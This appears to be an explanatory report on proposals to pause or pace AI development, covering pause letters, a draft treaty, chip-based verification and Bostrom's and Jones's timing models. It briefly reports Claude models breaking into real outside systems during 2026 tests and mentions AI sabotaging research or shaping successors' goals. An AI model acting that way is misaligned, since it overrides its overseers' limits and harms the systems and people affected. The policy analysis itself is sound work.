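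Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the delay sets Anthropic back. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of initial training and moved its computers to the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably lead an employee to speak out. Settling the question would require comparing Anthropic's training schedule from before the decision with how it used its computers afterwards.

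## Bans on superintelligence: ending them by scientific consensus and public consent

Anthropic will decide for itself when its training delay ends. Others have proposed halts that would move this decision from companies to scientists, the public or governments. Of three such proposals made between 2023 and 2025, only the latest names anyone who could end the halt.

### What would end each restriction

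*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months". Laboratories and independent experts were to spend that time writing safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". But the letter didn't make the end of the pause depend on finishing the protocols or name anyone to judge them. Nine days later, the institute conceded in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A laboratory that paused could therefore have resumed in September 2023 with most of the work unfinished and still claimed to have complied.

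No laboratory tested that reading, because they all kept building. When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) called for regulation instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had refused to sign the pause letter. He wrote in TIME that it asked for too little, and that nobody could calculate in advance what would happen at a given level of AI.

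In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 134,000 people have signed. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" "broad scientific consensus" that people will do it "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". These are minimum conditions, so a government could keep the ban even after both were met. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" and simply required adequate safety measures. His description would fit a licensing system, which has an office that receives applications and rules on them, but the statement does not provide for such an office.

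Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Their suggested conditions for ending it include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence.

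None of these conditions appears in the treaty's articles. They give the treaty unlimited duration and let an Executive Council amend it by consensus. The council starts with two members, the United States and China. Legally, then, these two governments could agree to end the ban for reasons unrelated to safety, or keep it after most scientists were satisfied.

| | Open letter, 2023 | Statement, 2025 | Draft treaty, 2025 |
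|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence |
| What ends it | Unclear, but not before six months | Scientific consensus and public buy-in, at a minimum | Agreement between the United States and China |
| Who judges | Nobody named | Nobody named | The two governments |
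| If the condition is never met | Unclear | The ban continues | The ban continues |

A country can leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. The other countries could still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force to stop it from building superintelligence.

### Whose consensus, and how broad

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. If 95% of the company staff and 60% of the other 65,000 people think superintelligence can be built safely, overall support is 62.5%, so there appears to be a consensus among the staff but not in the whole group.

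The experts also need a definition of "safe". In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. A workable criterion might be that 90% of experts put that chance below 1%. The statement contains no such numbers, and changing 1% to 0.1% could add years to the ban.

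Scientific and regulatory bodies have dealt with disagreement in different ways. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, aims for consensus on its reports and explains differing views when it can't reach one. It found a "discernible human influence" on the climate in 1995 but didn't call the human role in warming "unequivocal" until 2021, even though new measurements were coming in throughout. The Codex commission settled its dispute over beef hormones by a narrow vote, and the EU kept its ban anyway. The scientists at Asilomar were nearly unanimous, but Paul Berg had chosen who took part.

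Requiring unanimity would let almost anyone veto the end of a ban. Suppose superintelligence has become safe to build and each expert independently has a 95% chance of recognising this. A panel of 20 would agree unanimously only 36% of the time, and a panel of 100 less than 1% of the time. If 90% agreement is enough, the panel of 20 would approve ending the ban 92% of the time and the panel of 100 about 99% of the time. "Broad" consensus is therefore a much better criterion than full consensus, although at a 90% threshold a minority of just over a tenth could still keep the ban in place.

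Large panels are less useful against errors that experts share. If there is a 10% chance that the whole field relies on the same mistaken theory, a panel will wrongly approve a dangerous system about 10% of the time, no matter how many people sit on it.

Incentives could bias the result in either direction. The people who know most about a frontier system usually work for the company that built it, and many own shares that would rise in value if the experts approved. Some of those who worry most will have refused to work there. Safety researchers outside the companies may have the opposite incentive, because declaring the problem solved could end their funding. Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would leave few people who had ever built such a system.

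A ban also limits the evidence that could justify ending it. Under the draft treaty, researchers could study existing models and train small new ones, but not build stronger ones. Success on weak models is some evidence that an alignment method works, but the experts disagree mainly about whether it would still work on a system far more capable than its makers. Doubters could reasonably remain unconvinced for as long as the ban lasts, as happened with hormone-treated beef.

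*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal published by GovAI, relies on tests instead. When a model fails a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and notifies other developers, who pause related work. The developers may resume only after taking adequate precautions and meeting certain safety thresholds. Outsiders can check a test result more easily than a consensus, but someone still has to choose the tests, and Anthropic's experience with biology tests suggests that tests can stop being informative quite quickly.

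### What public buy-in would mean

In an October poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A September poll found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*).

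The Future of Life Institute's own American poll was more directly about superintelligence. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64% thought nobody should develop it until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while only 5% supported current unregulated development. These results don't establish the conclusion of the institute's president, Max Tegmark, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", because someone can want regulation and still want their country to develop it first, and some people presumably had no opinion.

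None of these results measures consent to ending a ban. To measure it, pollsters would have to ask whether people accept a particular plan to build superintelligence, given the safety evidence at the time. The 64% who want scientific agreement first might accept such a plan once scientists agreed, or still object for other reasons, such as losing their jobs. The statement also doesn't specify which public has to agree. This matters because superintelligence would affect every country, and a majority in American polls can't consent on behalf of people elsewhere.

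Using polls as a trigger would also bring back the problem of repeated checks. Suppose a government will lift the ban the first time a monthly poll of 1,000 people shows 60% support, and true support stays at 57%. Each poll has about a 3% chance of reaching 60% through sampling error, so the ban has about an even chance of being lifted within two years. A referendum on a date fixed in advance would avoid this.

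Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Americans have little confidence in either main party to manage AI. That is a reason against leaving the judgement to elected politicians, though doing so would be simpler. The citizens' board that reviewed recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is a more promising model. Its members learned enough to judge a specific proposal, which few telephone poll respondents can do.

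### Red-lighting and green-lighting

Carlsmith wants plans for a halt to cover approving the next step (green-lighting) as well as stopping progress (red-lighting). The plans should also leave room for the safety research that the halt is meant to make time for. He prefers a standing system, applied at each new level of capability, over a single pause after which the race resumes.

Within one country, approval of new AI systems could work much as it does for aircraft. A company would give a regulator its safety case, a documented argument that its next system is safe. The regulator would read the company's secrets, keep them from competitors, and decide whether to approve the system. Plans for pacing AI development within a country can rely on a regulator like this.

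Rival states have no neutral regulator. To judge an American safety case, an international body might need to know how the system was made, including its most valuable algorithms. If some of the body's staff were Chinese, or secretly worked for China, Carlsmith expects the United States to assume that those algorithms would leak at once. China would have the same worry about its own algorithms. A leak would also help any illegal project still running, so approving one system could make the rest of the ban harder to maintain.

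The draft treaty has a partial answer for small training runs. A country must report all the code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. The inspectors can't remove any data, though they could still remember ideas they see. That may be tolerable during a halt, because the larger permitted runs may use only techniques from an approved list. A step towards superintelligence would probably use new techniques, so the inspectors would have to see what each government most wants to hide. The treaty is therefore much better suited to blocking such steps than to approving them.

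Carlsmith considers sharing the secrets freely, but the leading country would have to give up its advantage in algorithms. He also suggests more neutral evaluators or AI-assisted evaluation, but doesn't claim that either would be enough.

### When a pause has no end date

Critics fear that a pause presented as temporary could become permanent, depriving people of the benefits of safe superintelligence. Nick Bostrom, who has calculated how long a delay would be worthwhile, includes this among the dangers of a pause. Some supporters reply that a realistic global ban would last until the world agreed that superintelligence was safe, or agreed to take the risk, rather than for a fixed period. Scher and colleagues similarly argue for preparing a halt that could last decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment is and leaders can choose a shorter halt later.

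The reply shows that these supporters aren't passing off a permanent ban as a temporary one, but agreement to lift it might still not come soon after the danger had passed. The timing depends heavily on what happens when governments disagree. The draft treaty provides for a review conference every three years. Suppose the United States and China consider lifting the ban only at these reviews, and each independently has a 20% chance of wanting to.

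| What happens if the two governments disagree | Chance that the ban ends at each review | Average length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| The ban continues | 4% | 75 years |
| The ban lapses | 36% | About 8 years |

Carlsmith mentions sunset clauses, under which powers lapse unless renewed, as one way to stop the institutions behind a halt from becoming entrenched. Such a clause would be risky for the ban itself, because one impatient government could end the ban for everyone by refusing to renew it. The draft treaty has a sunset clause only for emergency changes. Its technical director can change the limits immediately if inaction would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both powers approve it.

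A ban may be more likely to end before its safety conditions are met than to last too long. Carlsmith doubts that countries could keep up a halt for decades, since new leaders may withdraw and illegal projects may catch up. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

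### Checking a halt through chips

A country has more reason to respect a halt if it believes its rival is doing so too. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the risk of extinction is 50% if the country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if neither rushes. If the country cares only about extinction, it should keep to the halt unless it thinks there is more than an 80% chance that the rival is cheating. If it also considers a world run by the rival half as bad as extinction, and a world of shared power a quarter as bad, the threshold falls to about 37%, so moderate suspicion could end the halt.

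Inspectors can relieve some of that suspicion by counting chips. Scher and colleagues propose to ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and slightly below what some well-known 2025 models used. Runs above 10^22 operations would need approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. A cluster at that limit would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

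Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and power use. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track than old ones because TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML in the Netherlands makes all of the most advanced machines for printing them.

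At declared sites, inspectors could measure power use, install tamper-proof cameras and rerun a sample of the reported work. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, since training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model does.

The draft treaty's surprise inspections of suspected secret sites are a weak point because the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection of its own territory. Each could still monitor the other with satellites, spies and informants, and a veto would look suspicious, but a veto could give a cheater more time.

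AI progress may have weakened the plan too. Scher and colleagues designed it mainly to prevent training. They warned that if someone has trained an AI that can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors must also control how people use existing models, which is more intrusive. Anthropic's November declaration on automated research suggests such an AI may arrive soon.

### Why algorithms are harder to watch

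Better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computation. A few researchers can work on them with ordinary computers, without drawing the power a data centre needs. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, three years into a ban, a hidden cluster of 16 H100s running for two years could match a training run that used 2.7 × 10^25 operations with the original methods.

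Carlsmith uses a similar estimate, that the computation needed halves every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The table shows how long a secret project would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped completely.

| Secret project's computing power, compared with the leader's | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
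| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

Progress would probably slow during a ban, because fewer people would work on AI and they would have fewer chips for experiments. AI that does research could speed it up again.

The draft treaty therefore bans research into more efficient training methods and AI chips. To enforce this, the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum. The top companies have only a few thousand technical staff, so these measures might catch a large project. They are less likely to catch a small team with a new idea, and Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident no such team exists would require surveillance that is frightening in itself.

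He still thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident that nobody was building world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps a fair bit longer. Those would also be the most valuable years for safety research. But if scientists take as long to agree about superintelligence as the IPCC took to agree about the human role in warming, the ban will probably become unenforceable long before they reach agreement.

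## Bostrom's timing models: waiting until more safety work is worth less than the delay

Unlike a ban that lasts until scientists and the public agree, timing models include the losses from delay, and the wait ends once another year of safety work no longer justifies them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works through a series of such models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The optimal choice ranges from launching immediately to waiting for centuries, mostly because the models make different assumptions about whose losses count and how fast safety work progresses.

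### The marginal rule

Bostrom cites a minimalist model that Binder proposed in 2021, which has only two risks. Waiting carries a constant hazard m, the probability per year of dying before superintelligence arrives. Launching carries a one-off probability P of catastrophe, which safety work lowers at a rate λ. The chance of surviving a wait of t years and then a launch is

e^(−mt)(1 − P).

For anyone who has survived so far, a further year of waiting takes about m(1 − P) off that chance and adds about λP. The wait should end when the two are equal:

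λP/(1 − P) = m, that is, when P = m/(m + λ).

Suppose that the risk P starts at 50% and λ is 20% a year. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, so m is about 2.5% a year. The launch should wait until the risk has fallen to 11%, which takes 7.5 years. If instead the only loss that counts is the end of humanity, and threats other than AI would cause that with a probability of 0.1% a year, the launch should wait until the risk is 0.5%, which takes 23 years.

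With the 7.5-year wait, a person has a 74% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 50% for an immediate launch and 56% for the 23-year wait. Humanity's chance of surviving the launch is 88% after 7.5 years and 97% after 23. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can therefore want launches about 15 years apart if one gives priority to the survival of people alive now and the other to humanity's.

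The table shows the best wait for other values of λ, again starting from a 50% risk.

| Safety progress (λ) | Ordinary mortality (m = 2.5%) | Background extinction risk (m = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | Launch now, at 50% risk | 118 years, to 4.8% |
| 5% a year | 8.1 years, to 33% | 65 years, to 2.0% |
| 20% a year | 7.5 years, to 11% | 23 years, to 0.5% |
| 50% a year | 4.7 years, to 4.8% | 11 years, to 0.2% |

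Governments and companies may have their own values of m. If λ is 20%, a government that puts its chance of destruction in a nuclear war at 1% a year would launch AI at a risk of 4.8%, nearly ten times the level that is best for humanity's survival.

### The 97% break-even

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view in this paper, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient whose heart disease will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

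His simplest model has only two options, to launch now or never. People have 40 more years on average without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when x is below about 97%.

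If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, for a total of 60, the break-even risk would fall to 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, the break-even risk would rise to 67%.

Replying to comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on this model. The model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%. It also leaves out the option of launching later, which is usually better if the risk is high and safety work is reducing it at all.

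### Why very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch

The basic timing model adds that option. It also includes the years people live before the launch, which lowers the threshold slightly, to (m − m₁)/(m + λ), where m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. The table gives the best waiting times for a range of starting risks. Safety progress here means the share of the remaining risk that a year's work removes.

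| Safety progress | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% a year | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% a year | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% a year | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% a year | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

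The published table has 14.3 years in place of 31.4, an error that a reader found by recalculating it.

Waits are longest when safety work is neither very fast nor very slow. When it is very fast, the risk soon falls to the threshold, leaving little to gain from further waiting. When it is very slow, the threshold itself is high, because another year of waiting removes too little risk to justify the deaths. At a starting risk of 50%, the longest wait is about 9.6 years, when safety work removes about 8% of the remaining risk each year.

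Anyone who accepts this model and a 50% risk can therefore rule out a pause of several decades without knowing how fast safety work progresses. That conclusion depends heavily on the model's other assumptions. Bostrom tests three of them, and the next table shows how each affects the best wait at a starting risk of 50%.

| Assumptions | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | Now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
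| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | Now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| The same, and people are averse to risk | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting means giving a year of life less weight the later it comes. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. If the choice is to launch now or never, the break-even risk drops from 97% to about 44%. Discounting usually favours a longer wait, since most of the benefits of superintelligence lie far in the future. But it favours a shorter wait if life after the launch is much better as well as longer, because waiting postpones the improvement.

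Risk aversion lengthens the wait because most people value extra years less when they already expect many. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. But the effect is smaller than one might expect. At 10% progress a year, a risk-averse decision-maker would still launch at a risk of about 21%.

These assumptions matter little when safety work is fast. At a rate of 50% a year, the best wait stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years, but at 1% a year it ranges from zero to 29 years.

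### A surge of progress once the system exists

Safety researchers currently have to practise on models weaker than superintelligence. Bostrom expects their work to speed up once a system ready for launch exists, because they can probe it directly and use its abilities in their research, and then to slow as they solve the easier problems. In one of his scenarios, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that.

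| Risk when the system first exists | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1% |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.5% |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 26% |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 32% |

Each pause ends at a point where progress slows, as the marginal rule predicts. A risk that starts at 50% falls to about 26% after 1.3 years. Another year at the slower rate would cut the risk by about 1.3 percentage points but lower people's chance of living to see a successful launch by about 1.9 points.

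In this model, it can be better to reach the dangerous system sooner and then pause, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the system would otherwise take five years to build and the starting risk is 50%, the best plan is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, because a month of safety work achieves more once the system is finished than before.

This advice depends on the assumption that a finished system is harmless until its developer launches it. Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests in 2026, so a much more capable system might do serious harm during the pause. It might also be stolen. Either risk would make pausing late more dangerous and weaken the case for rushing to build the system.

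Bostrom also considers the possibility that systems close to superintelligence make the world more dangerous through new weapons or wars. If the death rate doubles once the system exists, the best pause at a 20% risk shrinks from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. Medical progress has the opposite effect because it reduces the harm from waiting. If the death rate instead falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch, the best pause at a 50% risk grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, and to 14.9 years with a lower discount rate.

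### A policy that responds to tests

The earlier models assume that the developer knows the risk and only needs to choose a launch date. In Bostrom's most realistic model, nobody knows the new system's risk, and seven possible values (1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%) are equally likely at the start. The developer runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, then gives more probability to the lower risks after a pass or to the higher ones after a failure. A computer works backwards from the final date to find whether launching or waiting is better at each time for each set of probabilities.

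The best policy is therefore to launch a system early if it keeps passing safety tests and to wait if it keeps failing them. In the same scenario, the average wait is 1.4 years for a system whose true initial risk is 1%, 4.9 years for one at 50% and 8.9 years for one at 99%. A developer who knew that the risk was 1% would have launched at once, so the 1.4-year delay comes from not knowing the risk.

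Testing can raise or lower the risk at launch, and it can lengthen or shorten the wait. In this scenario, it raises the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, with faster progress in the middle years, it cuts the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing is still worthwhile there by the model's measure, because good results save years of unnecessary waiting.

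The calculated benefit is small, between 0.06% and 3.6% of total value, partly because Bostrom assumes infrequent and fairly insensitive tests. He adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision. A policy like this would make a better stopping rule than a date if the developer published in advance which results would lead to a launch. Outsiders could then check whether the developer had followed it, but they couldn't check whether the tests measured the right thing.

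### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). There he took an impersonal view, which also counts people who might live in the future, and argued that even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. If a good future would last a billion years, delaying it by 10 million years loses 1% of it, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by just over one percentage point.

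The two papers are consistent because their answers apply to different groups of people. In the marginal rule, the loss from delay in this example is one billionth a year. With P starting at 50%, λ at 20% and no other threats to humanity, the best wait would be about 92 years. Adding a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year shortens the wait to the 23 years calculated earlier, so on the impersonal view the main reason to hurry is the danger from other catastrophes.

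Most people probably care about both the living and future generations. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the basic model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years, the risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%, and life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to about 1,008. So a fairly small concern for future generations is enough to overturn the advice to launch soon, at least when safety work is making steady progress.

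### How much risk to accept, and how much to spend

In Bostrom's models, people risk their lives mainly to gain longer ones. In the economics paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk people should take for higher living standards. In his main example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending human existence. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about six years of average consumption. He finds that people should keep using the AI until that multiple reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the annual risk. The multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra goods less.

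How soon it gets there depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter γ.

| γ | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the target multiple is 5. Today's multiple of 6 is already above that, so people should stop using the AI immediately, whichever row applies. Jones says both figures for the annual risk are made up, so a government can't use his rule to determine whether today's multiple is above or below the target.

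The cautious results also disappear if AI extends life. Jones (2025) reports in slides that even people with a γ of 3 should accept a risk of about 25% to cut death rates in half, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Most of the disagreement between Jones's cautious cases and Bostrom's models therefore comes from different assumptions about what superintelligence would provide.

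*‘The AI Dilemma’* extends Jones's 2024 model by adding the option of pausing for safety work. In August 2025 its author reported a coding error that had made the program select the best pause among nearby options rather than the best overall. In the corrected results, pausing is worthwhile in some cases.

A society can also pay for faster safety work while it waits. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that American agencies typically value a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. His central case assumes a 1% extinction risk over the next decade and that spending could remove half of it. If only people alive now count, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Including one future generation of the same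 size raises the best level to 29.5%.

Across ten million combinations of assumptions, the best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of them it is zero, because the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it. The case for spending something is stronger than the case for any particular percentage. For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

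Spending on safety research matters for a stopping rule because it can both improve safety and shorten the delay. In Bostrom's basic model with a 50% starting risk, raising annual safety progress from 10% to 50% cuts the best wait from 9.4 to 3.9 years and the risk at launch from about 19% to about 3%. A government unwilling to accept a long pause could therefore get much of the same safety from a larger research budget, if the money speeds up the research.

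### Objections that change the inputs

The most common complaint is that Bostrom counts only existing people. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this reckless and uncharacteristic of someone whose earlier work emphasised the vast number of people who might live in the far future. He thinks Bostrom's caveats let him disown the conclusions while the paper still encourages people to rush. Bostrom replied to similar criticism on the forum that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more complex view and so is worth working out. That is a fair defence of the calculation but a weaker one of the surgery comparison, which the paper presents as the appropriate one without that qualification.

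This objection is important, but it doesn't change the marginal rule. Someone who cares about future generations can use the same formula with a lower m, as in the 23-year example.

The best wait is also quite sensitive to the assumed life extension. If superintelligence raised average remaining life from 40 years to 60, rather than to 1,400, the best wait at a 50% risk and 10% progress would rise from 9.4 to 19.5 years. Forum critics also doubted that everyone would get the treatments, since governments or the rich might hoard them. Others pointed out that biology might extend life without superintelligence, and that Bostrom models this possibility without saying how likely it is.

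The models treat death as the worst outcome, but some critics worry about worse ones, such as a few powerful people using an obedient AI to dominate everyone else forever. If a failed launch were as bad as a successful one is good, the threshold in the marginal rule would be half as high. In the first example, this would delay the launch from 7.5 years to 11, when the risk would be 5.6%.

Nobody has measured λ, either. Bostrom's tables cover rates from no progress to 99% a year, and he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. The starting value of P is just as uncertain, so a developer eager to launch could satisfy the rule by announcing a favourable estimate of either. The rule is useful for working out what someone must believe to justify a given delay, but an outsider couldn't use it to check that a company had waited long enough.

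### Objections that change the rule

Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a developer should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before risking everyone's lives. No value of m or λ captures this requirement. Even a launch that is worth the risk on average would have to wait for consent. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. If so, the consent requirement would usually determine the launch date.

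Another critic pointed out that the models treat a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, because both leave the same expected number of years of life. Most people would find the second option monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing a random share of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress, even if the expected results are equal. In saying so, he concedes that expected years of life aren't all that matters, and anyone who agrees needs to maximise a different quantity.

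A third objection is that the launch might never come. If the model gives an optimal wait of three years, the critic argued, someone who runs it again a year later will get the same answer, because the calculation will cover a new set of living people. The basic model doesn't have this problem. The rule sets a level of risk at which to launch, and safety work brings the actual risk closer to that level each year. If average remaining life stays at 40 years, the threshold doesn't move, and after a year the three-year wait becomes a two-year wait. The rule is therefore time-consistent, meaning that its author would still have reason to follow it at every later date.

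People may not follow the rule consistently. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who means to swim but keeps putting off getting into the cold water. Someone who fears an imminent danger far more than a distant one can postpone the launch every time the date arrives. The same could happen if the people deciding were always neither old nor sick, and so had the least to lose by waiting. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but that a single dominant developer or an international body could keep delaying.

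### How a pause can backfire

The models assume that someone can choose the launch date and that nothing else changes. Neither is true, so Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. Several would slow safety work. Badly designed rules could replace research with paperwork. An exemption for national security could move development into secret military projects, which might be less competent at safety. AI companies might respond to a campaign by sidelining their own safety researchers.

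Other failures would make waiting more dangerous. A pause could prolong the world's exposure to harmful uses of existing AI, cause a recession, or start a conflict over which country was cheating. The authorities that enforce it could become oppressive. A pause could also come too early and achieve nothing visible, leaving people less willing to pause later, when it would help.

A pause could also make the eventual launch riskier. Work might continue in less careful countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving while developers built no new systems, capability could leap suddenly when the pause ended. Bostrom calls this an overhang.

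One forum critic replied that many of these describe failed pauses, and that a successful pause would also stop work on chips and algorithms. That is true, but governments have to decide whether to attempt a pause before they know whether it will succeed.

Bostrom thinks the kind of pause matters a great deal. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends on its own when a rival catches up, though leads are now so short that this would happen soon. A government moratorium could last longer but is more likely to outlive its purpose. A worldwide prohibition is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. In theory he prefers rules that allow a launch once it meets safety standards, but he thinks the standards could be hard to write precisely enough.

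The marginal rule gives a rough idea of when these side effects should determine whether to pause. With a starting risk of 50%, λ at 20% and ordinary mortality, the best wait is 7.5 years, which cuts the risk to 11%. An overhang would have to raise the risk back to about 40% before the pause did more harm than an immediate launch. But if the starting risk is 15%, the best wait is 1.5 years, and it raises a person's chance of surviving from 85.0% to 85.6%. A side effect that added one percentage point to the risk of the launch would more than cancel that gain.

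## Pacing by a monthly risk limit and a deadline

A developer that wants to wait can use Bostrom's models to choose a launch date, but a government that wants to slow reluctant companies needs a rule it can enforce. Supporters of "pacing" (deliberately controlling how fast AI advances) often don't say what that rule should be. Leicht warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that policymakers will turn to a flawed version if nobody works out a good one first.

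One possible stopping rule combines a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe with a deadline for AI's arrival. A company may continue while the risk is below the limit, and the government may not hold it back past the deadline. A government can promise both only if safety research reduces the risk quickly enough, and nobody has measured how quickly it does.

### Four ways to slow a company

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published four options in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland and colleagues wrote them in about a week and call them tentative. They would start with the simplest option and work towards better ones that are harder to carry out, using either the second or the third, but not both.

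| Option | Example | What ends or relaxes it | What a regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | Rules that allow training to resume are ready | Whether any computing power trains or improves models |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | The government lowers the minimums after measuring capabilities | How companies use their chips, and whether they publish the safety work |
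| Lag on models used for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Newer models become available as they age | Which model does each piece of research |
| Risk ceiling | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | Outside assessors find the risk below the limit | The risk itself |

The pause ends when a replacement is ready, whether or not the danger has fallen. Under the lag, a model automatically becomes available for research after nine months, even if it is dangerous. The lag improves safety mainly by delaying when an AI could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals.

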